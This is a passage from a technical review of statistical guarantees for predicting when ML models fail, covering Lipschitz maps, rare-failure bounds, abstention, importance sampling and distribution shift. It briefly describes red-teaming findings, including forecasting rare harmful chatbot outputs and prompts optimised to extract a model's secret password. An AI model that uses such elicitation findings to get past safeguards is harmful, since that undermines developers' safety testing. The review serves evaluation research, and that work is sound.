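This rules out the world of coin tosses, where η jumps between 0 and 1 from one tiny cell to the next. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give a learner for this case. It requires inputs made of d numbers, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and an upper bound on λ that the user knows in advance. The learner divides the input space into a grid of cubes with side r, finds the cube that contains x and computes the share of failures among the labelled inputs there. Its interval extends

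w + rλ√2

to either side of this share. The first term, w, allows for sampling error, and the second allows for the difference between η(x) and the average of η over the cube.

The second term should be λ times the greatest distance between two points in the cube. With ordinary Euclidean distance, this is r√d for a cube with side r in d dimensions. The printed formula has √2 instead of √d, which is correct for a square but makes the formula too narrow in three or more dimensions. In ten dimensions, the term should be more than twice as large.

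By Theorem 1 of the paper, the interval contains η(x) with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample. With at least that probability, the observed share is within w of the cube's average failure probability. That average is within rλ√d of η(x), because the failure probability at every point in the cube is within that distance of η(x). The formula for w does not divide δ among the cubes, so it is safest to read the guarantee as covering one test point at a time. A guarantee for the whole map needs the same correction as before.

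By Theorem 2, most inputs get narrow intervals once there is enough data. The cubes shrink as the number of labels m grows, with side r = 1/m^(1/(8d)). In two dimensions, the side reaches 0.1 only after 10^16 labels, so the theorem proves that narrow intervals are eventually possible but doesn't help decide how much data to collect. The paper's formula for w is also very loose. With 100 equally common cells, w falls to 0.05 only after about 37 million labels. Counting the labels in each cell and applying the simpler interval gives the same margin with 738 labels per cell, and the rest of the argument still works.

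### The cost in labels

In the runway detector example, suppose the weather varies between landings, so that failure is random at a given angle and distance. With both settings scaled from 0 to 1, a grid with side 0.1 has 100 cells, each covering 0.6 degrees of angle and 0.39 nautical miles of distance. The map needs 738 simulated landings per cell, or about 74,000 in total. If λ = 1, so the failure probability can change by at most 0.1 over 0.6 degrees, the full margin at any point is 0.05 for sampling plus 0.14 for variation within the cell.

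| Dimensions | Side of a cell | Cells | Labels | Margin if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/10 | 100 | 74,000 | ±0.19 |
| 2 | 1/29 | 841 | 621,000 | ±0.10 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 10 billion | 7.4 trillion | ±0.37 |
| 10 | 1/64 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 8.5 × 10^20 | ±0.10 |

These totals assume that a simulator can place the same number of samples in every cell. They would be higher for data from ordinary operation, because rare cells fill slowly. A pointwise map is practical for two settings if the simulator is fast, but for ten settings even the coarse grid would need too many samples.

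More sophisticated estimators still need more data as the dimension d grows. A nearest-neighbour method estimates the value at x by averaging the outcomes of the closest labelled inputs. According to Barber, its typical error for a Lipschitz function falls in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data in two dimensions and 4,096 times as much in ten. However, both Barber and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the data some methods need depends on the number of directions in which the inputs actually vary. If ten recorded settings always move together along two directions, that number is two.

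The value of λ has to come from outside the data. Two neighbouring cells with very different failure rates can show that a proposed λ is too small, but no finite sample can show that it is large enough, because η might spike between the sampled points. A larger λ also makes the intervals wider. Barber cites a 1997 result by Low that an interval which must be valid at a given point for rough functions cannot become narrower when the true function is smoother. An engineer who picks λ = 10 to be safe gets a within-cell margin of ±1.4 on the grid of 100 cells, which is uninformative because failure rates lie between 0 and 1.

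### Jumps at the decision boundary

Sammut objects that smoothness is the wrong assumption for failure prediction, even where it suits the task itself. Suppose there are two labels and p(x) is the probability that the true label is 1. The base model fails with probability p(x) where it outputs 0 and 1 − p(x) where it outputs 1, so the failure probability η switches between these values at the decision boundary. The two values are equal only if p(x) = 1/2, so η is continuous there only if the base model switches labels exactly where the best possible classifier would, which is very unlikely to result from training.

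The talk illustrates this with two classes whose inputs follow bell curves around −1 and 1, and a base model that outputs 1 from 0.5 upwards. If the classes are equally common and both curves have a standard deviation of 1, then p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)) and the best boundary is at 0. The base model is wrong with probability 0.73 just below 0.5, where it outputs 0, and with probability 0.27 just above it, where it outputs 1. Between x = 0.49 and x = 0.51, η falls by 0.46, so λ would have to be at least 23. Closer pairs of points on either side of 0.5 would require larger values of λ, without limit.

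But engineers know where this boundary is, because they can run the base model on any input. They can therefore smooth η separately within each predicted class. By Sammut's theorem, η is as smooth as p inside each of these regions. In the example, p never changes by more than 0.5 per unit of x, so λ = 0.5 is enough on either side of the boundary. The Lipschitz learner only needs to split every grid cell by predicted class. A cell that the boundary crosses then becomes two cells, each with its own 738 labels. This also works for more than two labels if the probability of each label is smooth.

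Splitting inputs by the model's output works less well when the outputs are not a short list of labels. Nearly every long answer from a chatbot is different, so splitting prompts by answer would leave about one prompt in each group. A robot's chance of failure may change suddenly where its gripper starts to miss a handle, and the motor commands may not reveal where that happens. Even for image classifiers, p may jump. If people agree on the label of almost every photograph, p goes from nearly 0 to nearly 1 somewhere between the cats and the dogs, and nobody knows exactly where.

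### Smooth predictors and smooth worlds

Engineers can make a failure predictor Lipschitz, for instance by limiting the size of its weights, but this implies nothing about η. A predictor that outputs 5% for every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero whatever η is, even in the coin-toss example. Where η jumps, a continuous predictor is bound to be wrong. In the example with two bell curves, any continuous predictor that takes only x as input is off by at least 0.23 on one side of the cut.

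In *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, Khosravani (2026) builds a classifier on the second kind of smoothness. A trained encoder turns each image into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers, and a classification head turns the embedding into a score for each class. The margin of a class is its score minus the highest score among the other classes. Suppose a labelled image has a margin of at least m for its true class, and margins change by at most L per unit of distance between embeddings. Then for an image whose embedding is at distance s from the labelled one, the margin of that class is at least m − Ls, and the margin of every other class is at most Ls − m. The classifier outputs a label only if every head that satisfies limits like these would choose it, and otherwise abstains.

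The experiments used the test images of CIFAR-10 and of SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With labels for only 50 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, chosen so that their neighbourhoods covered as many others as possible, Khosravani's method could assign a label to 80% of the set. It could label 51% when the 50 images were chosen at random, and 14% when they were chosen to be far apart. The encoder had already learned from the training images, so the method needed more data than the 50 labelled images. More labels did not always help. On SVHN, the share fell from 78% to 61% when the neighbourhood method chose 5% of the images instead of 0.5%. Khosravani explains that new labels also change the trained head, its margins and its Lipschitz constants.

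The method certifies that all the permitted heads agree, but Khosravani makes clear that they may agree on a wrong label. If the encoder places a picture of a dog among the cats, every permitted head may label it a cat. Certifying that the label is correct requires an additional assumption about the world, such as that the classes are well separated in the embedding.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) offers a simpler case of a proof about a predictor. It analyses guardrail classifiers, which decide from a language model's internal activations whether a text is harmful. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score. Within a box of activations, the lowest score is always at one particular corner, so if the classifier flags that corner, it flags the whole box. The proof covers infinitely many points without sampling. But it does not establish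 that every harmful text produces activations inside the box, or that no harmless text does.

Even the predictor's own Lipschitz constant can be hard to compute, although for a head with one linear layer it follows directly from the weights. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) treats the constant for a whole standard pretrained network as intractable and uses a local estimate instead, so its certificates hold only where that estimate meets a further condition.

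### Failure regions with sharp edges

If the same input always gives the same outcome, η is 0 inside the safe region and 1 inside the failure region, so no value of λ satisfies the Lipschitz assumption across the boundary. But many failures happen when some measurement crosses a limit, as when a robot's distance to an obstacle reaches zero, and that measurement may still be smooth. If it changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and a test run stays on the safe side of the limit by a margin m, then every input within m/L of the tested one is also safe, and showing this requires no statistics.

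*Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (2021) uses the Lipschitz assumption to divide the input space recursively. Cells known to fail give a lower estimate of the failure probability, and adding the undecided cells gives an upper one. Only cells near the edge of the failure region have to be divided further. For cells of side r in d dimensions, their number grows roughly as (1/r)^(d−1) instead of (1/r)^d. With side 0.1 in ten dimensions, that is on the order of a billion cells instead of ten billion.

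The edge is also where learned classifiers lose their guarantees. Tubul, Tamar and colleagues (2025), in *From Configuration-Space Clearance to Feature-Space Margin*, study classifiers that predict whether a robot in a given position would hit an obstacle, as a fast substitute for an exact geometric check. They define the clearance of a position as its distance to the nearest position with the opposite outcome. Their bound applies only to positions with a clearance of at least c. To derive it, they lay a grid over the space of positions, fine enough that no cell containing such a position includes both outcomes, and give the classifier one bell-shaped feature centred on each cell. They prove that a weighted sum of these features separates the collisions from the free positions with some room to spare, and then apply a known result for classifiers of this kind. An average error of ε with confidence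 1 − δ takes at most

(1/ε²) × [35.1 × (√d/c)^(9d/4) + 8 ln(2/δ)]

labelled positions. For a robot with two joints, c = 0.1 and ε = δ = 5%, that is about 2.1 billion. For six joints it is about 8 × 10^22. Halving c multiplies the two-joint figure by almost 23, and as c approaches zero the bound goes to infinity.

Much of the label requirement comes from the method of proof. The two-joint grid has only about 225 features, for which a VC bound for linear classifiers requires roughly 150,000 labels. For six joints, the same bound requires about 160 billion, so the number of labels still grows exponentially with the number of joints.

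Positions near the edge have no guarantee, so Tubul and colleagues assume that the classifier gets all of them wrong when they bound the error over all positions. Their algorithm therefore halves c and doubles the sample until this zone is small enough to keep the total error below the target. They acknowledge that the result is impractical as it stands. The guarantee is also only an average over positions, even far from the edge. Yet the algorithm already computes the clearance of every sampled position, and by definition all positions closer to a sample than its clearance have the same outcome as the sample. A list of samples with their clearances is therefore a pointwise map with no errors, though it has gaps near the edge.

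### Which distance to use

Every Lipschitz assumption depends on how the distance between inputs is measured. For images, the obvious measure is the difference between pixels. Changing a photograph very slightly rarely changes what it shows, so the assumption is plausible over tiny distances. But even a small CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and two different photographs are almost never close enough for the assumption to narrow the interval. Pixel distance also exaggerates some harmless changes. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the cat image by a factor of four, the result was far from the original in pixel distance, but the network still recognised the cat.

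Distances between embeddings are more useful, because a trained encoder places images of similar things near one another. But the encoder can also give nearly the same embedding to images with different outcomes. An interval for η at an embedding is then an interval for an average over all the images mapped there, so a pointwise map of embeddings is only a coarse map of images. The problem is worst if the encoder belongs to the base model, since the images the model misclassifies are often those the encoder has placed among the wrong neighbours. Khosravani also notes that all certificates must be recomputed whenever the encoder changes.

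Recent experiments suggest that distances in the base model's own feature space add little information beyond its confidence. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found that most such distances capture how well separated the classes are, which the network's highest class probability already reflects. One distance did improve failure prediction when combined with confidence. It measures how far an image is from its nearest neighbours in the predicted class, using only the part of the image's features that the main directions of variation do not explain. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), methods based on feature distance could not certify an error rate of 5% on CIFAR-10 from 250 images, although this result comes from a single training run of one network. Neither experiment tests the Lipschitz assumption directly, but if the assumption held with a small λ in these spaces, distance to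 known failures and successes should have been more informative.

The Lipschitz assumption is easiest to defend for a few physical settings in a simulator, such as the angle and distance of a landing aircraft, because the dimension is low and an engineer may have independent reasons to expect the failure rate to change gradually. Someone still has to decide how many degrees of angle count as much as a nautical mile, because λ depends on that choice. The map also covers only the recorded settings. If fog varies but isn't recorded, the interval at each point describes the failure rate for the simulator's mix of weather, which may be far from the failure rate on a foggy day.

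## When failures are rare

Suppose a base model fails on one input in a thousand. A predictor that never raises an alarm is then right 99.9% of the time, so a bound of ε on overall error limits misses only if ε is smaller than the failure rate. If engineers can accept missing 10% of failures, ε must be 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. For the class of 2^100 candidates, the bound for the realizable case then requires about 723,000 labelled inputs, compared with 7,230 for ε = 0.01. When no candidate fits perfectly, keeping the gap between true and measured error to 0.0001 requires about 3.6 billion labelled inputs.

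The model succeeds on nearly all of these inputs, and successes carry no information about misses. A sample of 723,000 contains about 723 failures, and applying the same counting argument to failures alone gives the same number, (69.3 + 3.0)/0.1 = 723. If a simulator could generate failing inputs in the proportions seen in operation, 723 of them would be enough, plus some successes to limit false alarms. Otherwise, engineers have to keep running the model until it has failed 723 times.

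### Certifying a miss rate

Testing a fixed predictor on a fresh test set takes less data, but again only the failures in the set help measure its miss rate. A predictor that misses more than 1% of failures has at most a 0.99^299, or 4.95%, chance of catching all of 299 independent failures. So if it catches all 299, its miss rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence. At a failure rate of 0.001, collecting 299 failures takes about 299,000 runs. A looser limit of 10% takes 29 failures, or about 29,000 runs.

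If the predictor misses some of the test failures, the binomial bound for fresh test sets still applies, with failures in place of inputs. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues call this binomial tail inversion in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026). One miss raises the number of test failures required from 299 to 473, and two misses raise it to 628. The 20% miss rate in the earlier table is based on only 50 failures, so its upper bound is about 32%.

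The test failures must be a random sample of those that occur in operation. Bug reports and deliberate searches over-represent the kinds of failures that people notice or find easily, so catching 299 of those in a row is weak evidence about the rest.

### Precision at a low failure rate

If π is the failure rate, r the share of failures that raise an alarm and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

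If a monitor catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 1% of successes, its precision depends on how often the base model fails. In a million runs at a failure rate of 0.1%, the monitor catches 900 of the 1,000 failures and raises 9,990 false alarms, so its precision is about 8%. At a failure rate of 5%, its precision would be 83%. Precision on a test set with extra failures therefore does not carry over to operation, but the miss rate and false-alarm rate do if the extra failures are typical.

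A precision of 8% may be good enough if a person checks every alarm, because the alarms cover only about 1.1% of runs and catch 90% of the failures. If each alarm stops a robot, the operator may want at least half of the alarms to be correct, which requires a false-alarm rate of at most 0.09%. Testing for this rate is easy because nearly every run is a success, and about 3,300 successes without a false alarm are enough to confirm it at 95% confidence.

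### Separate bounds on misses and false alarms

*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, by Farid, Snyder and colleagues, includes a toy problem in which minimising overall error gives a useless predictor even with unlimited data. The predictor observes one random number between −1 and 1 but not a second one drawn from the same range. The base model fails if the two add up to at least 1, which happens 12.5% of the time. Even when the observed number is 1, the chance of failure is only one half. A predictor that never raises an alarm therefore achieves the lowest possible overall error, 12.5%, but misses every failure.

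If failures and successes get equal total weight, the best rule is instead to flag every input whose failure probability is above the overall failure rate, which here means every observed number above 0.25. This rule catches 94% of failures and raises false alarms on 29% of successes. Its overall error is 27%, more than twice the error from never raising an alarm.

To get a guarantee for a weighted error, Farid and colleagues use PAC-Bayes theory. Engineers first choose a prior, which is a probability distribution over predictors, without looking at the N training examples. Training then produces a second distribution, the posterior, and each new environment gets a predictor drawn at random from it. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, the posterior's average error on new examples is at most its average error on the training examples plus

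R = √((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)),

where KL is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. It plays the role that ln|H| played for a finite class. If the prior gives equal weight to 2^100 candidates and the posterior selects one, KL is 69.3, the same as ln|H|. A prior that is already close to a good predictor makes KL much smaller, so the team trained the prior on a separate set of examples.

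The class-conditional version bounds (1 − λ) × miss rate + λ × false-alarm rate. Setting λ to 0 gives a bound on the miss rate alone, and setting it to 1 gives one on the false-alarm rate. The bound is the same weighted error on the training sample plus

(5/3)√((1 − p) ln(2/δ) / (Np)) + C × R.

Here p is a cautious estimate, from the sample, of the share of the rarer outcome. The first term accounts for uncertainty about how common the two outcomes are. The second is the ordinary PAC-Bayes margin multiplied by C = λ/p₀ + (1 − λ)/p₁, where p₀ and p₁ are cautious estimates of the shares of successes and failures. For the miss rate, C is about 1 divided by the failure rate.

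That multiplication makes the bound much looser when failures are rare. With N = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and a posterior equal to the prior, R is 0.02. At a failure rate of 25%, the last term adds 0.08 to the bound on the miss rate. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it adds 20, which makes the bound useless because a miss rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 at that failure rate would take about 700 million runs, including 700,000 failures.

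Farid and colleagues remark that a fixed number of examples of the rarer outcome is enough for a given bound. This is true of the first added term but not of the last one as printed. It does hold for a simpler bound that applies the ordinary PAC-Bayes formula to the failures alone. If the posterior again equals the prior, about 330 failures would give a margin of 0.1, however rare failures are.

#### Drones and grasping

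The first experiments used a small drone that chooses a manoeuvre from a depth image. The failure predictor receives the four latest depth images, 20 times a second, and must warn of a crash about half a second ahead because the drone needs that long to stop. In the standard setting, obstacles stood in random places. In the occluded setting, extra obstacles stood behind the first ones, where the drone could not see them at the start. The prior and the posterior were each trained on 10,000 simulated environments.

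In the second set of experiments, a robot arm tried to lift one of three mugs from a table. It failed if it did not lift the mug or pressed on it too hard. The team took three versions of the arm's policy from different stages of training.

| Task | Policy's failure rate | Bound on overall error | Error in simulation | Errors on hardware | Miss rate the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, standard | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 | 51% |
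| Drone, occluded | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 | 30% |
| Mugs, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 | 70% |
| Mugs, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 | 58% |
| Mugs, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 | 29% |

The bounds were about three percentage points above the simulated errors, which is unusually tight for neural networks. They limit overall error, so the last column divides each bound by the failure rate to show what share of failures the predictor could miss if all its errors were misses. The best mug policy fails least often, so it has the weakest implied limit on misses even though its error bound is the lowest. The team also computed class-conditional bounds on misses and false alarms, and the simulated rates were close to those too.

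On the real drone, the predictor missed no crashes, but only 2 of the 15 standard flights and 9 of the 15 occluded ones would have ended in a crash. At 95% confidence, the miss rate could therefore be as high as 78% for standard flights and 28% for occluded ones.

Every policy in these tests failed at least 12% of the time. Farid and colleagues say their approach, like statistical methods in general, is limited when policies succeed around 99.9% of the time. For such policies, a meaningful guarantee may require a very large number of samples unless engineers can assume more about the policy or the data.

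### Abstaining to limit both errors

Sometimes no predictor can keep both error rates low without abstaining. In the toy problem, catching 95% of failures means raising false alarms on 31% of successes, however much data there is. A predictor could instead output "succeeds" for observed numbers below 0.22, "fails" above 0.84, and abstain in between. It would then misclassify 5% of failures and 5% of successes, and abstain on 31% of inputs.

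Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, study how much data it takes to learn such a rule. The user sets a limit for each of the two error rates, and the learner tries to abstain as little as possible within them. For a class of rules with VC dimension d, each error rate exceeds its limit by at most

C√((d ln(en) + ln(1/δ)) / n),

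where n is the number of training examples with that outcome, e is the base of natural logarithms and C is now an unspecified constant. For misses, n is the number of failures. Even if C were 1, a VC dimension of 4 and 300 failures would allow the miss rate to exceed its limit by 0.32. The amount of unnecessary abstention shrinks at a similar rate, but with the total number of examples.

The paper also proves a minimax lower bound. No learner that stays within the limits, or exceeds them only slightly, can keep unnecessary abstention below the order of √(d/n) in every case, where n is now the size of the whole sample. The proof assumes that failures and successes are equally common, so it does not settle how unnecessary abstention grows as failures become rarer. Learners that do not randomise also need some slack in the limits. In one constructed example, a rule that meets both limits exactly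 never abstains, while every rule strictly inside them abstains on everything.

In a test on simulated telescope data, the task was to tell two kinds of particle shower apart. The best version of the method kept both average error rates just under 5% by abstaining on 43% of inputs, compared with 60% for an earlier method.

*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) proposes a joint guarantee that the probability of either error rate exceeding its limit is at most δ. It leaves abstentions out of the error rates altogether, which matters a great deal when failures are rare and hard to recognise. In the toy problem, the abstaining rule flags 30% of failures, misses 5% and abstains on the other 65%. Its miss rate is 5% of all failures but 14% of those on which it gives a verdict. Users can't tell from either rate alone that the rule abstains on most failures, so they should also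 ask for the share of failures on which it abstains.

### Reweighting and synthetic failures

Reweighting makes each failure count for more during training, often enough that failures and successes have equal total weight. This affects which predictor training selects, but it adds no evidence about where the model fails because the sample still contains the same failures.

Equal weighting also changes what the scores mean. Suppose a predictor trained this way correctly outputs 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, for a population in which half of all inputs fail. If the actual failure rate is 0.001, the odds become 9 × 0.001/0.999, so the failure probability is only about 0.9%. Engineers must make this correction before using the score as an estimate of η(x). Likewise, a bound on the equally weighted error differs from a bound on how often the predictor will be wrong in operation.

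SMOTE, a popular alternative, creates synthetic failures. It picks a failure at random, picks one of that failure's k nearest neighbours among the other failures, and places a new one at a random point on the line between them. Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues (2025), in *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling*, show that reweighting and oversampling aim at the same balanced distribution. They also bound the gap between a predictor's average loss on the synthetic failures and its average loss on true ones. If the loss is Lipschitz and the real failures do not leave parts of their region too thinly covered, the gap is of order

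1/√n + (k/n)^(1/d),

where n is the number of real failures and d the number of input dimensions. Generating more synthetic failures does not reduce either term. With 300 real failures and the usual k = 5, the second term is 0.13 in two dimensions and 0.66 in ten, and halving it in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as many real failures. The term covers the error from interpolation, since the line between two failures may pass through inputs on which the base model succeeds. For the same reason, synthetic failures cannot count towards the 299 in a test.

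*Predicting the Reliability of an Image Classifier under Image Distortion* (Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) compares such remedies. Its predictor receives six distortion settings, including rotation, brightness and the amount of rain, and predicts whether an image classifier's accuracy on pictures distorted with those settings stays above a threshold. Most random settings pushed accuracy below the threshold, so "reliable" was the rare outcome. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of rare cases found, averaged over five kinds of predictor.

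| Images | No remedy | Reweighting | Copying rare cases | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Fashion | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| ImageNette | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

All three remedies helped, but interpolating new cases did no better than copying the old ones. Nguyen and colleagues then used a statistical model of the classifier's accuracy to choose each new setting for data collection, favouring those that looked reliable or uncertain. On CIFAR-10, this found 130 reliable settings among 600, compared with 27 for random sampling. Together with SMOTE, it raised the F1 score by roughly another 2 to 8 points over the best alternatives. Guided sampling is the most promising of these remedies because it adds real examples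 of the rare outcome. But the chosen inputs no longer come from the operating distribution, so any guarantee about operation needs a separate random test set or a correction for how the inputs were chosen.

### Learning from weaker agents

Guided sampling needs some failures to start from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell in about one episode in 110,000. Testers would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, and many more to train a failure predictor.

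Earlier versions of the agent fell far more often, and the training process had already recorded their starting postures and outcomes. The team trained a network on these records to predict failure from the starting posture and a description of the agent, such as how long it had trained. To find a failure of the final agent, they drew a batch of random postures, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. This took a median of 33 episodes across five agents, compared with 110,000 for random testing. In a driving simulator, where hitting a wall counted as failure, the median was 5 episodes, compared with 1,000.

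The method works best if the failure probability is a product g(x)h(θ), where g depends only on the starting posture and h only on the agent. An agent that fails 1,000 times as often then provides examples for learning g 1,000 times as fast. The final agent's h remains poorly known, but a search only needs to rank the postures, and g is enough for that. A monitor also needs an alarm threshold, which has to come from data on the final agent.

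Training can break this assumption, because it tends to remove the failures the agent has already encountered. Uesato and colleagues also reran the postures that had led to falls during training. One of the five humanoid agents no longer fell from any of them, although it still fell from others. A predictor trained on weaker agents could likewise rank postures the final agent has mastered as risky and miss a new kind of failure. PAC bounds on such a predictor apply to the mixture of agents in its training data, so certifying its miss rate on the final agent still requires failures from that agent.

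The predictor can also help estimate the final agent's failure rate through importance sampling. Testers sample the postures it rates as risky more often, then give each observed failure a weight that cancels the oversampling. The estimate is right on average however poor the predictor is, as long as every posture that can lead to failure has some chance of being selected. For the humanoid, getting within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% probability took 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing. But if the predictor greatly underestimates the chance of one kind of failure, a small sample will usually contain no failures of that kind, and the estimate will be too low.

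Dietrich and colleagues turn a weighted estimate into a guarantee. They draw part of the sample from the operating distribution and the rest from a learned failure-prone set, which keeps the weights bounded. If half comes from each, the margin at 95% confidence includes a term of about 17/N for N runs. A plain test that finds no failures certifies a failure rate of at most 3/N, so the plain test gives a stronger guarantee when N is small, while the weighted method is better when N is large. In a simulation of braking cars, the gap between the weighted method's bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for plain sampling.

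### Estimating how often a model fails

Estimating how often a model fails takes much less data than learning where it fails. About 3,000 runs without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, but they provide no examples for learning where the failures occur. For a chatbot that answers billions of queries, even 0.1% may be far too high, but evaluation sets usually contain only hundreds or thousands of queries.

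Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from queries that have not yet produced a failure. Because a chatbot's answers are random, each query x has an elicitation probability η(x), the chance that it produces a given kind of bad behaviour. Engineers can estimate this by sampling many answers or by computing the probability of a particular harmful answer. The method converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score. The method therefore fits a line to the ten scores and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

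For example, suppose the line puts the score at −2 for the riskiest query in 100 and −1.5 for the riskiest in 1,000, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.06% and 1.1%. Every tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to the score. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore score −0.5, a probability of 19%, though the forecast does not identify which query that is.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues' typical error was still a factor of about 50, partly because many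 of these probabilities are tiny. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key piece of the instructions, their typical error was a factor of 1.5. All these forecasts assume that evaluation queries and later ones come from the same distribution.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why the forecasts tend to be too high. Even when the tail is exactly a straight line, fitting it to the ten highest scores biases the forecast upward for almost any realistic sample size. A tail that bends can add to this bias or offset it. Overestimating the risk is the safer mistake, but the forecast can be much too low if a rare group of very risky inputs is missing from the evaluation set.

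They built such a case with a simulated robot that has to cross a grid. Layouts full of traps make up 0.15% of all layouts, so a set of 100 contains none about 86% of the time, while a set of 2,000 contains three on average. Fitting a line to the scores of trap-free layouts cannot reveal the layouts full of traps. In another case, a language model had to keep a password secret, and the rare group was prompts optimised to extract it. For one password, the line predicted a success probability of about 35% for the riskiest prompt, but the true figure was 93%.

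Their remedy is to fine-tune the base model until its failures are easier to forecast. The training penalises forecast errors and blocks changes that would make the model fail more. For the password model, this reduced the squared forecast error for the riskiest prompt about 60-fold. Ordinary training against leaks made the model about equally safe but reduced that error less than 20-fold. Both models were small. The training data also included prompts of the rare kind for other passwords, so the experiment does not show that the method helps with a kind of failure nobody has seen. Engineers would also have to retest any failure predictor they built for the original model.

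The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating a failure rate from the network's internal structure, without finding a failing input. If a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each were independently active on 1% of inputs, the estimate would be 0.01^20 = 10^−40. But features that contribute to the same failure may well occur together, which would make the true rate far higher. The group reported that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

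## Inputs that differ from the training data

A bound on a failure predictor's error holds for one distribution of inputs and can be useless for another. For example, a predictor that is wrong about all steep landing approaches and no others has a low error rate where steep approaches are rare, but would be wrong every time at an airport where all approaches are steep. If no input is more than M times as common under the new distribution as under the old one, an error rate of ε can grow to at most Mε. If some new inputs never occur under the old distribution, no such M exists, and the bound does not limit how often the predictor is wrong about them. Robot alarms and probes on language models have both lost accuracy in practice when conditions changed.

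*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019, which may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19. Like most of this literature, the paper assumes covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not. For a failure predictor, this means the base model must still fail on the same inputs as before. Retraining the base model breaks this assumption, and a change in something nobody recorded, such as fog, can also break it.

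Kalai and Kanade (2021) point out in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that even under covariate shift, the problem is impossible in general because the old and new inputs may not overlap at all. The theoretical answer is for the learner to abstain on inputs whose labels the data don't settle. Users then treat the base model as possibly failing on those inputs.

### Where the data settle the label

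*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies classifiers that may abstain but are never wrong when they answer. It assumes that the labels contain no noise and that the true rule belongs to a known class H. The version space is the set of rules in H that agree with every label in the sample, and the disagreement region is the set of inputs on which at least two of these rules differ. The classifier abstains inside this region and gives the rules' shared answer outside it.

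That answer cannot be wrong. The true rule agrees with every label, so it is in the version space, and any answer shared by the whole version space is also the true rule's answer. The argument does not use probabilities, so it holds for every input and under any distribution. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other strategy with this guarantee can answer on more inputs. If a learner answers on an input where two remaining candidates disagree, at least one of them contradicts its answer, and that candidate could be the true rule.

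This result has two uses. If the labels are those of the original task, the disagreement region contains every failure of a base model that fits the whole sample. If the labels are "fails" and "succeeds", we get a failure predictor that abstains whenever it could be wrong. Khosravani's image classifier, which abstains unless all permitted heads agree, works similarly.

For example, suppose the true label is 1 when a number x is at least t, and 0 otherwise. A base model learns t from m labelled numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Let a be the largest sampled number with label 0 and b the smallest with label 1. Every threshold between a and b fits the sample, so this gap is the disagreement region. The chance that no sample lies within a distance s below t is (1 − s)^m, so the average distance from a to t is about 1/m. The average distance from t to b is also about 1/m, so the gap's expected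 length is about 2/m, or 0.002 for 1,000 samples.

If the base model puts its threshold in the middle of the gap, it fails only between that point and t, on about 0.05% of inputs on average. But after a shift, all the new inputs might lie there, and the base model would get every one of them wrong. The selective classifier would abstain on all of them. It would still answer at x = 5, far outside the sampled range, because every threshold between a and b gives 5 the label 1. This answer would be wrong if the true label switched back to 0 above x = 2, but then the true rule would not be in the class.

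### How large the disagreement region can be

For some other classes, the disagreement region shrinks at a similar rate under the training distribution. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) bounds the region's probability by a constant times (k + ln(1/δ))/m, where k is the largest number of labelled inputs needed, at any stage of the sampling, to determine the version space. For the threshold, k is 2, because a and b determine the version space.

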